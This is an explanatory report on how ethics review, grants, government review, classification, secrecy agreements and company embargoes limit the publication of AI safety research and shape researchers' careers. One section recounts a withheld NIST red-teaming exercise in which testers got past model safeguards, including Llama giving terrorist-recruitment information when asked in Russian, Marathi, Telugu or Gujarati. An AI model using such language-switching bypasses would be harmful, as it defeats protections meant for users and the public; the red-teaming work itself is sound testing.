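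Ethics review at universities is itself a form of prior approval. A professor who wants to test whether a chatbot can talk people into bad financial decisions must usually get a committee's permission before recruiting anyone. Technical researchers, who have less practice with this process, rated it a bigger obstacle than other groups did. The review is meant to protect participants, but a slow one can delay a study for months, by which time the model may have changed.

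Distrust goes in both directions. One doctoral student suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against traditional academia because they thought much of the good research had come from elsewhere. If this prejudice is common, a professor could use her academic freedom to publish a sound result, but the people who build the models might not read it.

### When money or access disappears

Research with human participants costs far more than computational research, so it depends more on grants. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, became impossible after they lost a major grant, even though the proposal was complete. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, presumably excluding salaries. A department that loses its grants will probably move towards the cheaper work, regardless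 of which kind is more important.

In 2025, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds much of the country's university research in computer science, cancelled more than a thousand grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. It singled out projects on diversity and on misinformation. Courts later ordered it to restore some of the money. A study of how chatbots spread false medical advice could be classed as misinformation research or not, depending largely on how the researchers had described it two years earlier.

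Tenure protects a professor's job when a grant is cancelled, but not her laboratory. If she loses a $600,000 grant that pays for two postdoctoral researchers and three students, she keeps her post and her right to publish. Those five people may have to leave, and they would have done most of the experiments. Her colleagues may notice which words appeared in proposals whose grants were cancelled and leave them out of their own, without anyone telling them to change their research.

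A government can also interrupt access to a model that researchers depend on, as the June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. If a doctoral student loses access to a model after completing 60 of 100 planned trials, she can publish those 60 without objection from her university, but she can't finish the experiment and another laboratory can't repeat it. The fundamental research exclusion wouldn't help her, because it protects her right to share her findings but doesn't give her a right to use a company's model.

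## How government review, political direction and classification work

A government that employs safety researchers can keep their findings from the public in three different ways. Suppose Mara joins a government institute, repeats her chatbot tests there and writes a report. Her editors may send it back because 98 trials are too few to support her conclusion. A minister may accept the science but hold the report until after a trade summit. Or a security official may classify the twelve prompts, and Mara could then go to prison for publishing them.

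| Control | Who decides | Proper grounds | If Mara publishes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial review | Managers and scientific reviewers | Errors, weak evidence, confidential company data | Discipline or dismissal |
| Political direction | Ministers, or officials they appoint | The government's priorities and timing | Discipline or dismissal |
| Classification | An official with legal authority to classify | Likely damage to national security | Loss of clearance, possible prosecution |

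Outsiders often can't tell whether review, political direction or classification stopped a report. For example, a minister who dislikes a finding can ask for more trials, and the request will look like ordinary editorial review.

### Who sets the UK institute's agenda

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. It is a directorate of a government department, and no law guarantees its independence, so ministers can change its remit or move it to another department without asking Parliament.

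The UK's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it a wide field that included cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

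The change was narrower than the new name suggests. The institute still studies whether AI can manipulate people and how society will cope as AI spreads, but a scientist who wanted to study discrimination by hiring software would probably have had to find another employer.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute chooses subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on solutions. It also says that government priorities inform the institute's future topics. It doesn't explain who makes the final decision when the institute's scientists and a minister disagree.

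Andy Burnham abolished the institute's parent department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, so a reorganisation can damage a research programme even if no minister objects to the research.

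Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role meant that a worrying result could reach the prime minister the same day, but it also made it harder for outsiders to know whether the institute's technical priorities came from its scientists or from Downing Street.

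### What the UK institute publishes

In 2023, the government promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", but said it would share results only where this was safe and appropriate. The institute now says in its agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. It also omits all details of its research on dual-use science, meaning AI that is good at scientific tasks and could therefore help someone misuse science.

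If the institute keeps its methods secret, such as the exact questions it uses to test models for weapons knowledge, criminals can't learn from them and companies can't train their models to pass. But if it keeps a project's objective secret, outsiders don't know the project exists, so they won't notice if a minister cancels it.

The AI Security Institute still publishes a lot. It recently compared the hacking abilities of different models and found that two leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well as private frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute also published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests.

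It can also be frank about weaknesses in its methods. In one project, it asked models for help with crimes such as embezzlement and used another model to sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. It acknowledged that the tests used only text, measured only whether the model complied, and gave each model a single request with no follow-up.

The institute tests unreleased models with the companies' permission. The government decided in 2023 that the institute would not be a regulator or control whether a company could release a model. Like METR, the institute therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, even though taxpayers pay its staff.

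Those staff are civil servants, so the rules on clearing public comments in advance apply to them, with the allowance for scientific experts that the head of the civil service confirmed. The Civil Service Code also forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave and even if they have never seen a secret document. If Mara left for a university, she could criticise the institute's published work, but she couldn't reveal an unpublished failure rate she had learned while working at the institute.

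### A letter the prime minister wanted published

Political direction can also get a document published. On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to brief Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

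The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' letter, in which they warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They also thought AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they said they remained highly uncertain about this.

Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI at the time, and the letter supported his case. The directors' judgment may still be right, and they may well have wanted the public to read the letter. But a prime minister who can have such a letter published within a day can also withhold one that undermines his case, and few people outside government would know about it.

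### Review and political direction in the United States

President Biden's administration created the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including searching foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

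The latest name follows President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits and not acknowledge the old term, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017).

This order limits authors' choice of words but does not interfere with their findings. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans, so a reader of a federal report on an ordinary chatbot might think it is about something much more powerful.

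In ordinary editorial review at NIST, technical readers and managers check a scientist's manuscript, and an editorial review board has to approve it before release. A company might have the same right of approval, but NIST is bound by federal scientific integrity policies that forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political purposes.

In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to undo changes they had made to their scientific integrity policies under a 2021 Biden memorandum. He also told them to put a senior appointee in charge of handling alleged violations of his new standards for science, so appointees may have to judge complaints about the administration that appointed them.

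Even a strong integrity policy protects findings better than it protects research agendas. An official would clearly violate it by changing Mara's 38 failures to 28, but if he cancelled her next 98 trials and assigned her to study Chinese models, he could say he was setting priorities, which is part of his job.

The Constitution doesn't give Mara much protection either. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that public employees don't speak as citizens when they make statements as part of their official duties, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them from being disciplined by their employer for those statements. Mara would have a stronger claim if she wrote an opinion article in her free time.

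### What the US centre has stopped publishing

CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, so a staff shortage might partly explain why it stopped publishing.

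Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, The Information had described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

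Critics fear that the new arrangement could let the White House soften findings to please technology companies. Others think closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press did not identify any case of the White House changing a report.

The centre still publishes some material. On 24 November, it asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Unlike a guide to running tests, a report that a named company's model failed one might embarrass that company. The guide doesn't answer Congress's question about the missing reports.

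Partners can also publish work the centre helped with. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could have both good and bad uses. It was the first test from Scale's research partnership with the centre, which began in February 2025. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

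The centre gets access to private models through voluntary agreements, and it signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Companies sometimes describe the results themselves. In a blog post about its work with the American and British institutes, OpenAI credited NIST with insights about two new vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. A company has little reason to volunteer a result that would hurt its sales, so readers also need the government's own account.

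Outsiders also need to know what the tests are for. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't check whether the centre has skipped a test it was supposed to run.

### NIST's unpublished red-teaming report

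The best-known case of a withheld government safety report predates these changes. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI, as part of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

The teams attacked a platform for building AI applications, a video avatar generator, a security product and Meta's Llama model. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The teams also tested NIST's own list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

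NIST never published the resulting report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

In a short blog post, *unofficial publication*, one participant confirmed in a personal capacity that the report "was never published", noted that this was in January 2025, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The post is good evidence that a finished report existed, but the participant was inferring the motive for not publishing it from the date, as any outsider could.

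If WIRED's sources are right, officials may have guessed what the incoming administration would dislike and acted without being ordered to. That would be very hard to prove, because there would be no written order. A former NIST employee also said such studies had been very difficult to release even under Biden, so the change of president is not a full explanation.

Participants and observers have suggested other motives. One participant suspected that the new administration objected to material on diversity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The problem may also have been an ordinary editorial one, since the report criticised NIST's own risk categories and described faults in four organisations' products, and reviewers could reasonably have wanted to check both. But editorial problems usually only delay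 a report, and NIST has not publicly indicated that it is still revising this one.

Hostility to red-teaming itself seems an unlikely motive, because the Trump administration called for this kind of testing in its July 2025 AI action plan. The administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

The same NIST programme has published other work under Trump. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) describes a pilot evaluation of seven AI applications from five organisations. The pilot tested them in three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder), using three methods that included red-teaming and user trials. NIST's *Search Publications by* listing for Amironesei also includes a manual for planning similar evaluations, released in September 2026.

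These releases show that the new administration did not suppress the whole programme, but they don't explain what happened to the earlier report. A chatbot revealing television spoilers is a much less awkward subject than one explaining how to join a terrorist group. To compare the two decisions properly, an outsider would need to know what NIST's reviewers wrote about each report.

A journalist could request the missing report under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST might refuse, arguing that the report was a draft and part of the agency's internal deliberations, which the act lets agencies withhold. The act also protects properly classified information, but nobody in these accounts claims that the report was classified. If it had been, its authors probably could not have discussed its contents with WIRED.

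### How information becomes classified

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, a US official can classify a report only if four conditions are met. The official must hold classification authority from the president, directly or by delegation. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must concern one of several listed subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

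Information is classified as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information also sets a date for declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25, though some information can stay secret longer.

The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare an agency embarrassment. They also can't classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. The directive behind the fundamental research exclusion relies on the same idea.

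Most people who mark documents as classified don't decide what is classified. If Mara copies a paragraph from a Secret report on nerve agents into her study of chatbots, she must mark that paragraph Secret, even though she has no authority to classify anything. She should mark the other paragraphs separately. Her agency may then be able to publish the 38 failures and withhold the chemistry.

In Britain, officials mark documents Official, Secret or Top Secret, but the marking doesn't by itself make disclosure a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, most civil servants commit an offence only if they make a damaging disclosure about certain subjects, such as defence or international relations. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence from their work without authority, and prosecutors don't have to prove damage.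 Ministers can extend this stricter rule to other people by notifying them in writing. These could include an institute researcher who works closely with the intelligence services. These duties continue after a person leaves the job.

### What a cleared researcher signs

To see classified information in the US, Mara needs a security clearance, which usually follows an investigation of her finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. She also needs a reason to see the particular document, so even a Top Secret clearance doesn't let her browse other agencies' files.

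Before a researcher gets access to classified information, she signs a standard secrecy agreement (Standard Form 312). She promises never to disclose classified information without authorization. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she must ask before disclosing it. She also agrees to give the government any money she earns from a forbidden disclosure. These promises have no end date.

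That form doesn't make her submit everything she writes. A stricter agreement applies if she gets access to "sensitive compartmented information", which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. She must then submit any writing, including fiction, that contains such information, appears to contain it, or describes activities related to it, and must wait for permission before showing it to anyone without access. The agency should answer within 30 working days. Her duty to submit lasts for life.

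Suppose Mara works at an agency for two years, testing whether chatbots could help foreign spies, and leaves at 32. At 70, she writes a novel about a scientist with the same job. If the plot draws on intelligence activities she knew about, she has to send the manuscript to the government for review before publishing it. She wouldn't have to submit a book unrelated to intelligence activities, such as a cookbook.

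A leak doesn't end Mara's duty of secrecy either, because information stays classified until the government declassifies it. If a newspaper prints a classified report, a professor who never had a clearance can discuss it freely, but Mara can't confirm that it is genuine.

### Separate rules for nuclear information

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material or its use to produce energy is "Restricted Data" unless the government has removed it from that category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified without an official having to classify it. It has no automatic declassification date, and people usually need a separate clearance from the Department of Energy to see it.

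If an AI safety researcher asks a chatbot how to build a nuclear bomb and it answers correctly, the answer may be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on her screen. She probably wouldn't know, because she isn't allowed to see the information she would need to check it.

It is less settled whether the government can enforce the rule against private people who work only from public sources. In 1979, the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

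Safety researchers can avoid the problem by working with cleared experts. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce to test AI for national security risks. According to NIST, the taskforce's first members included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Defense, and other agencies. A nuclear scientist at one of those laboratories can judge a chatbot's answer and tell the company that its model is dangerous without revealing which sentence was correct.

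### What the courts have allowed

The main American decision on secrecy agreements is Snepp v. United States (1980). Frank Snepp had worked for the CIA in Vietnam and had promised to get the agency's approval before publishing anything about it. He published a book about the fall of Saigon without asking.

For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that Snepp's book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, because he had broken his promise to submit the manuscript. He had to hand over all his earnings from it. The majority reasoned that an author may not realise which harmless-looking detail could expose a source, so the agency needs a chance to review the manuscript before publication. It also thought the government could impose reasonable restrictions of this kind even without an express agreement.

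The three dissenting judges objected that the government was taking the profits from a book that revealed no secrets. They also warned that an agency could use its review to delay or discourage criticism. The majority decided the case without hearing oral argument, which seems hasty for a rule that has since affected many authors.

Snepp lost because he skipped the review. In Edgar v. Haines (2021), five former government employees challenged the review itself, arguing that the rules of the CIA, the Department of Defense and two other agencies were too vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and allowed long delays. One of the five, the former naval investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for a decision on his book about the torture of prisoners.

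A federal appeals court accepted that the five plaintiffs had the right to sue but rejected their claims. It applied the standard from Snepp and found the review systems reasonable. It also held that the rules weren't too vague, partly because authors can ask if they are unsure whether to submit something. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

Neither decision allows an agency to censor a book because it is embarrassing. The Edgar case was about the rules as a whole, so authors can still sue over particular deletions. But a lawsuit takes time and money, and judges tend to defer to agencies on what would harm national security. An author writing about current events may prefer to accept doubtful deletions and publish sooner.

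### Government posts with and without clearance

Many government safety researchers never face the rules that come with access to classified information. When Lutnick renamed the US centre in 2025, its tasks included unclassified evaluations, which staff can do without that access. A researcher there can test a public chatbot, put a paper on the results through NIST's editorial review, and later write about her career without submitting the manuscript for review.

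| US government post | Before she publishes work for the agency | After she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No clearance | Agency's editorial review | No duty to submit her writing |
| Secret or Top Secret clearance | Editorial review and a check for classified information | Must never disclose classified information, and must ask if unsure |
| Access to intelligence sources and methods | Editorial review and a security review | Must submit related writing for life |

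A government researcher without a security clearance must still keep some information secret. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without authority can go to prison for up to a year. If OpenAI gave Mara an unreleased model to test, she would have to protect its details even though they had nothing to do with national security.

Jobs at the British institute also vary in whether they involve classified material. Some staff need to see it because the institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and with defence scientists, while others can study persuasion with public models and volunteers. A job applicant should therefore ask what clearance a post requires, and what agreements come with it, before asking how often the team publishes.

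Review also causes difficulty for teams in which only some members have held clearances. Suppose Mara, who has no clearance, writes a paper on chatbots and cyberattacks using only public data. Her coauthor, Daniel, spent a year reading intelligence reports on the same subject. Daniel may still have to submit the draft, and he may be unable to tell Mara why a reviewer wants to remove a paragraph, even if she wrote it herself. If she had written the paper alone, she could have published that paragraph without review.

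## How publication limits affect reputation and later jobs

When a company blocks Mara's paper, neither the public nor anyone who might later offer her a job learns about the chatbot. Scientists use publications to show what they can do, so someone who has spent five years on work she can't show has to find another way to convince a new employer that she is good at it.

### How hidden work affects a job offer

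An employer can read a candidate's published paper, see who cites it and ask an independent expert about it. To judge unpublished work, the employer has to rely on people who saw it, such as the candidate's manager or a colleague who has since changed jobs. The old employer may release the work, but possibly years after the candidate needed it.

Suppose Mara and her colleague Priya both spend three years at a company that publishes nothing. Mara makes four important discoveries and Priya makes none. A rival company that knew this would offer Mara $600,000 a year and Priya $300,000. But the rival sees only two similar CVs and offers each of them $450,000, so the secrecy costs Mara $150,000 a year and earns Priya the same amount.

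Mara's company knows what she has done, so it can keep her by paying slightly more than $450,000, while Priya takes the rival's offer. If the rival notices that people who leave this company tend to be like Priya, it will offer the next one less, and good researchers will have even less reason to leave. Secrecy can therefore save a company money on its best staff, even if it adopted the secrecy for other reasons.

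References can undo some of this damage. However, Mara's manager may not want to lose her, and he can't describe her discoveries to a competitor. He can call her outstanding, but managers write that about a lot of people. A former colleague who now works for the competitor can't describe them either, but if she recommends Mara, her new boss already knows whether to trust her recommendation. Mara's prospects may then depend on where her friends now work.

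### What each kind of employer looks for

Employers differ in how much they need to see in public. The table describes typical hiring, and individual employers vary.

| Employer | Evidence that usually matters most | How unpublished work can count |
|---|---|---|
| University | Papers, grants, letters from outside scholars | Barely, since the outside scholars can't read it |
| Frontier company | Technical interviews, earlier systems and papers, recommendations from staff | Former colleagues can vouch for it |
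| Nonprofit | Trial tasks, public writing, references | A good trial task can make up for it |
| Government | Applications and interviews scored against set criteria | The candidate can describe her role without revealing results |

Publication limits cause the most difficulty for careers in universities. When a professor comes up for tenure, her department usually asks scholars elsewhere to assess her research. If her best work is in a company's private files, those scholars can't assess it.

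Companies sometimes hire people with no record in AI. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, had a mathematics degree from Cambridge, two International Mathematical Olympiad medals and some experience trading commodities. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. OpenAI could assess his ability during those six months.

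A researcher who works for a frontier company can also point to its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and contributed to GPT-4 and GPT-5 before she moved to Anthropic. Anthropic could see how those models behaved, even if it couldn't see every experiment behind them. But hundreds of people work on such a model, so its success is much stronger evidence of a team founder's ability than of a junior member's.

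British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, and a hiring panel can give a candidate credit for work that nobody outside her company has read. Governments have still filled some senior safety posts with people who were already well known. In 2024, the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute. He had published for years, led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit. His appointment is very weak evidence about the chances of an applicant without papers.

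Publishing can also lose a researcher goodwill. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, he had rebuked board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. A researcher who hopes to work for a particular company may decide it is safer not to publish criticism of it.

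### What studies of scientists' careers can measure

Most studies of AI researchers' careers rely on publication records, which makes publication limits hard to study. A researcher whose employer stops her from publishing disappears from the data, just like one who retired or lost interest.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used the affiliations on papers to trace moves between universities and companies. Researchers whose work had more impact were more likely to move to a company. This fits the idea that companies use publications to find talent, though prominent researchers may also be more interested in company jobs. After the move, researchers' influence, measured by citations, rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed.

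Akcigit and colleagues found that publications fell by 65% among AI researchers who left universities for industry. With a fall that size, a researcher who had published four papers a year at a university would publish seven over the next five years instead of 20. A hiring committee would notice the gap but couldn't tell how many of the 13 missing papers the company had blocked and how many she had never written.

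It would be more useful to know whether people in her position can get university jobs again. Even very large studies of academic careers can leave this out. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) covers 11,535 professors who changed universities and 208,168 who didn't, but excludes people who left academia.

Moving can also change a researcher's reputation without changing her output much. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) compares scientists who went abroad with similar colleagues who stayed in India. Citations rose faster for those who moved, but any lasting difference in how many papers they wrote was weak. Better colleagues may have improved their work, or readers may have paid more attention to it because it came from a better-known institution. If the second explanation is right, a frontier company's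 name might bring similar attention to the few papers it lets its staff publish.

Publication limits are probably riskiest for people at the start of their careers. Houssard cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs now go directly into industry. They arrive with only the papers they wrote as students, and if a company keeps their work private for four years, a university has little more than those papers to judge them on. A 50-year-old with 100 papers can easily withstand a four-year gap.

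None of these studies separates safety researchers from other scientists or records which papers an employer blocked. There seems to be no estimate of how much a blocked safety paper reduces its author's chances of getting another job.

Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic generative AI papers might make it possible to estimate how publication limits affect researchers' chances of getting university jobs. The company probably has less reason to delay papers on other subjects, such as biology, so an economist could compare how often its researchers in the two fields got university jobs before and after the rule. If the rate fell for generative AI but not for biology, publication limits would be one plausible cause. But demand for generative AI experts has also grown, so some may have stopped applying to universities because companies offered them more money.

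### Whether secrecy traps researchers

Secrecy might trap researchers in their jobs, because nobody outside can see what they have achieved. Or a famous employer's name and the knowledge they gain there might make up for the missing papers. There are no good statistics on this, so the best evidence comes from people who have publicly explained why they changed jobs.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and papers to be free of publicity language and legal hedging.

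He clearly still had other career options despite the secrecy. Several funders were interested in backing a security nonprofit if he started one, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence powerful models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a company job would be easier to leave than a nonprofit that donors had just funded.

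But Carlini had been publishing for years by the time he had these choices. He spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic before he accepted, and admits someone else might not have got the same assurances about their research. A junior colleague who had obeyed DeepMind's rules and published nothing would have had much less bargaining power.

Joe Carlsmith also had a long public record when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that this might be the best way for him to help the world through the transition to advanced AI, though he wasn't sure. He settled his publishing terms before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks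 only for himself. He said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

Tom Cunningham moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to METR. eWeek reports that he left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publishing some kinds of work, the dispute described earlier. At METR, he studies how to measure AI's abilities and models how AI might improve itself. METR's description of his career lists an assistant professorship in Stockholm, jobs at Facebook and Twitter, and research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI published that research, so his public record included work from a restrictive employer as well as his earlier jobs.

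Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that governments won't find the political will to restrain AI companies while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible. Someone who has worked on a company's safety team probably knows better which questions an evaluator should ask, so METR may value his experience even though he can't share Anthropic's secrets.

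Coxon's case is the most famous of these, but it doesn't fit either prediction well. He spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He left because of the danger of the race to build superintelligence, and he doesn't seem to have complained about publication review. He announced no new job, and Exame's *Ele trabalhou no Claude e no ChatGPT* (2026) says he was leaving the AI industry.

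Coxon co-authored a system card and a paper on making the inner workings of models easier to trace. But he was almost unknown, and neither publication seems likely to explain why his resignation post got more than 115 million views. His jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic gave him an audience that few scientists get from a paper. It is unclear whether a university would hire him.

These moves suggest that a well-known company's name helps people get jobs at other companies and at evaluators. They don't show whether someone who has published almost nothing can return to a university, the move that secrecy would be most likely to prevent.

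### Why public resignations are a poor sample

Most people who change jobs don't publicly explain why. Suppose 200 researchers leave frontier companies in a year, 20 of them mainly because of publication limits and 180 for other reasons, such as pay or family. If half of the first group and 5% of the second explain their departures in public, there will be ten statements about publication limits and nine about other reasons. A reader would conclude that publication limits caused about half the departures, when the true share was 10%.

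*Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists prominent researchers who left after raising concerns about safety, governance or the direction of AI. A list of resignations like this can't show how many researchers left for higher pay, or how many had the same concerns and stayed.

People with money or good job options are also more likely to speak publicly. Carlini called it a huge privilege to dictate the terms of his own employment. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still had equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A researcher whose visa or mortgage depends on her next job may prefer to leave quietly, so the published explanations probably omit many of the people secrecy hurts most.

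Some researchers speak out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A study of resignations alone would miss both researchers. But both were giving opinions about the industry's future, and a company might react differently if an employee posted its unpublished test results.

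### When an employer's name counts against the research

Working for a famous employer can bring a researcher more readers but make them less willing to believe her. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly for this reason. He was tired of its publishing constraints, but he also wanted to be less biased and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He especially wanted to warn governments that AI was improving quickly, a warning people often dismiss as hype when it comes from a company.

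He also thought he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI and could now achieve more from outside. He said these reasons were hard to rank, so publishing limits were only part of the explanation. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for AI policy research and advocacy, and has since founded one, AVERI, which promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies.

He lost access to some information about OpenAI's newest models when he left the company. Meyer reported that OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work, but that he hadn't decided whether to accept them because they might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Research that depended on OpenAI's help could have faced the same doubts as research he did as its employee.

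Some of this distrust has a good statistical basis. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safety test gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. If a university that would publish any result runs the test once and gets a favourable one, a reader can be about 73% confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose a company runs three independent tests and publishes one favourable result if it gets any. A safe model will produce at least one favourable result 99% of the time, and an unsafe one 66% of the time, so the reader's confidence that the model is safe should rise only to about 60%. Even if the published test is identical to the university's and its author is honest, the reader has to allow for results the company might have kept private.

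This is unfair to a researcher whose company really did run only one test. She can announce the test before she runs it, or state how many others the company ran. But she may need permission from the same people who decide what to publish. If they refuse, her reputation suffers because of a policy she didn't choose.

The discount should apply differently to bad news. A company has little obvious reason to invent a failed test of its own model, so readers might reasonably believe such a report more readily than the same report from a rival. However, a company that wants governments to restrict its competitors could benefit from making AI in general look dangerous. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he admired Coxon's courage but considered predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to the Hindustan Times.

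In medicine, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested this distrust in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent American doctors summaries of imaginary drug trials, varying each trial's quality and funding source. Among the 269 doctors who responded, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones.

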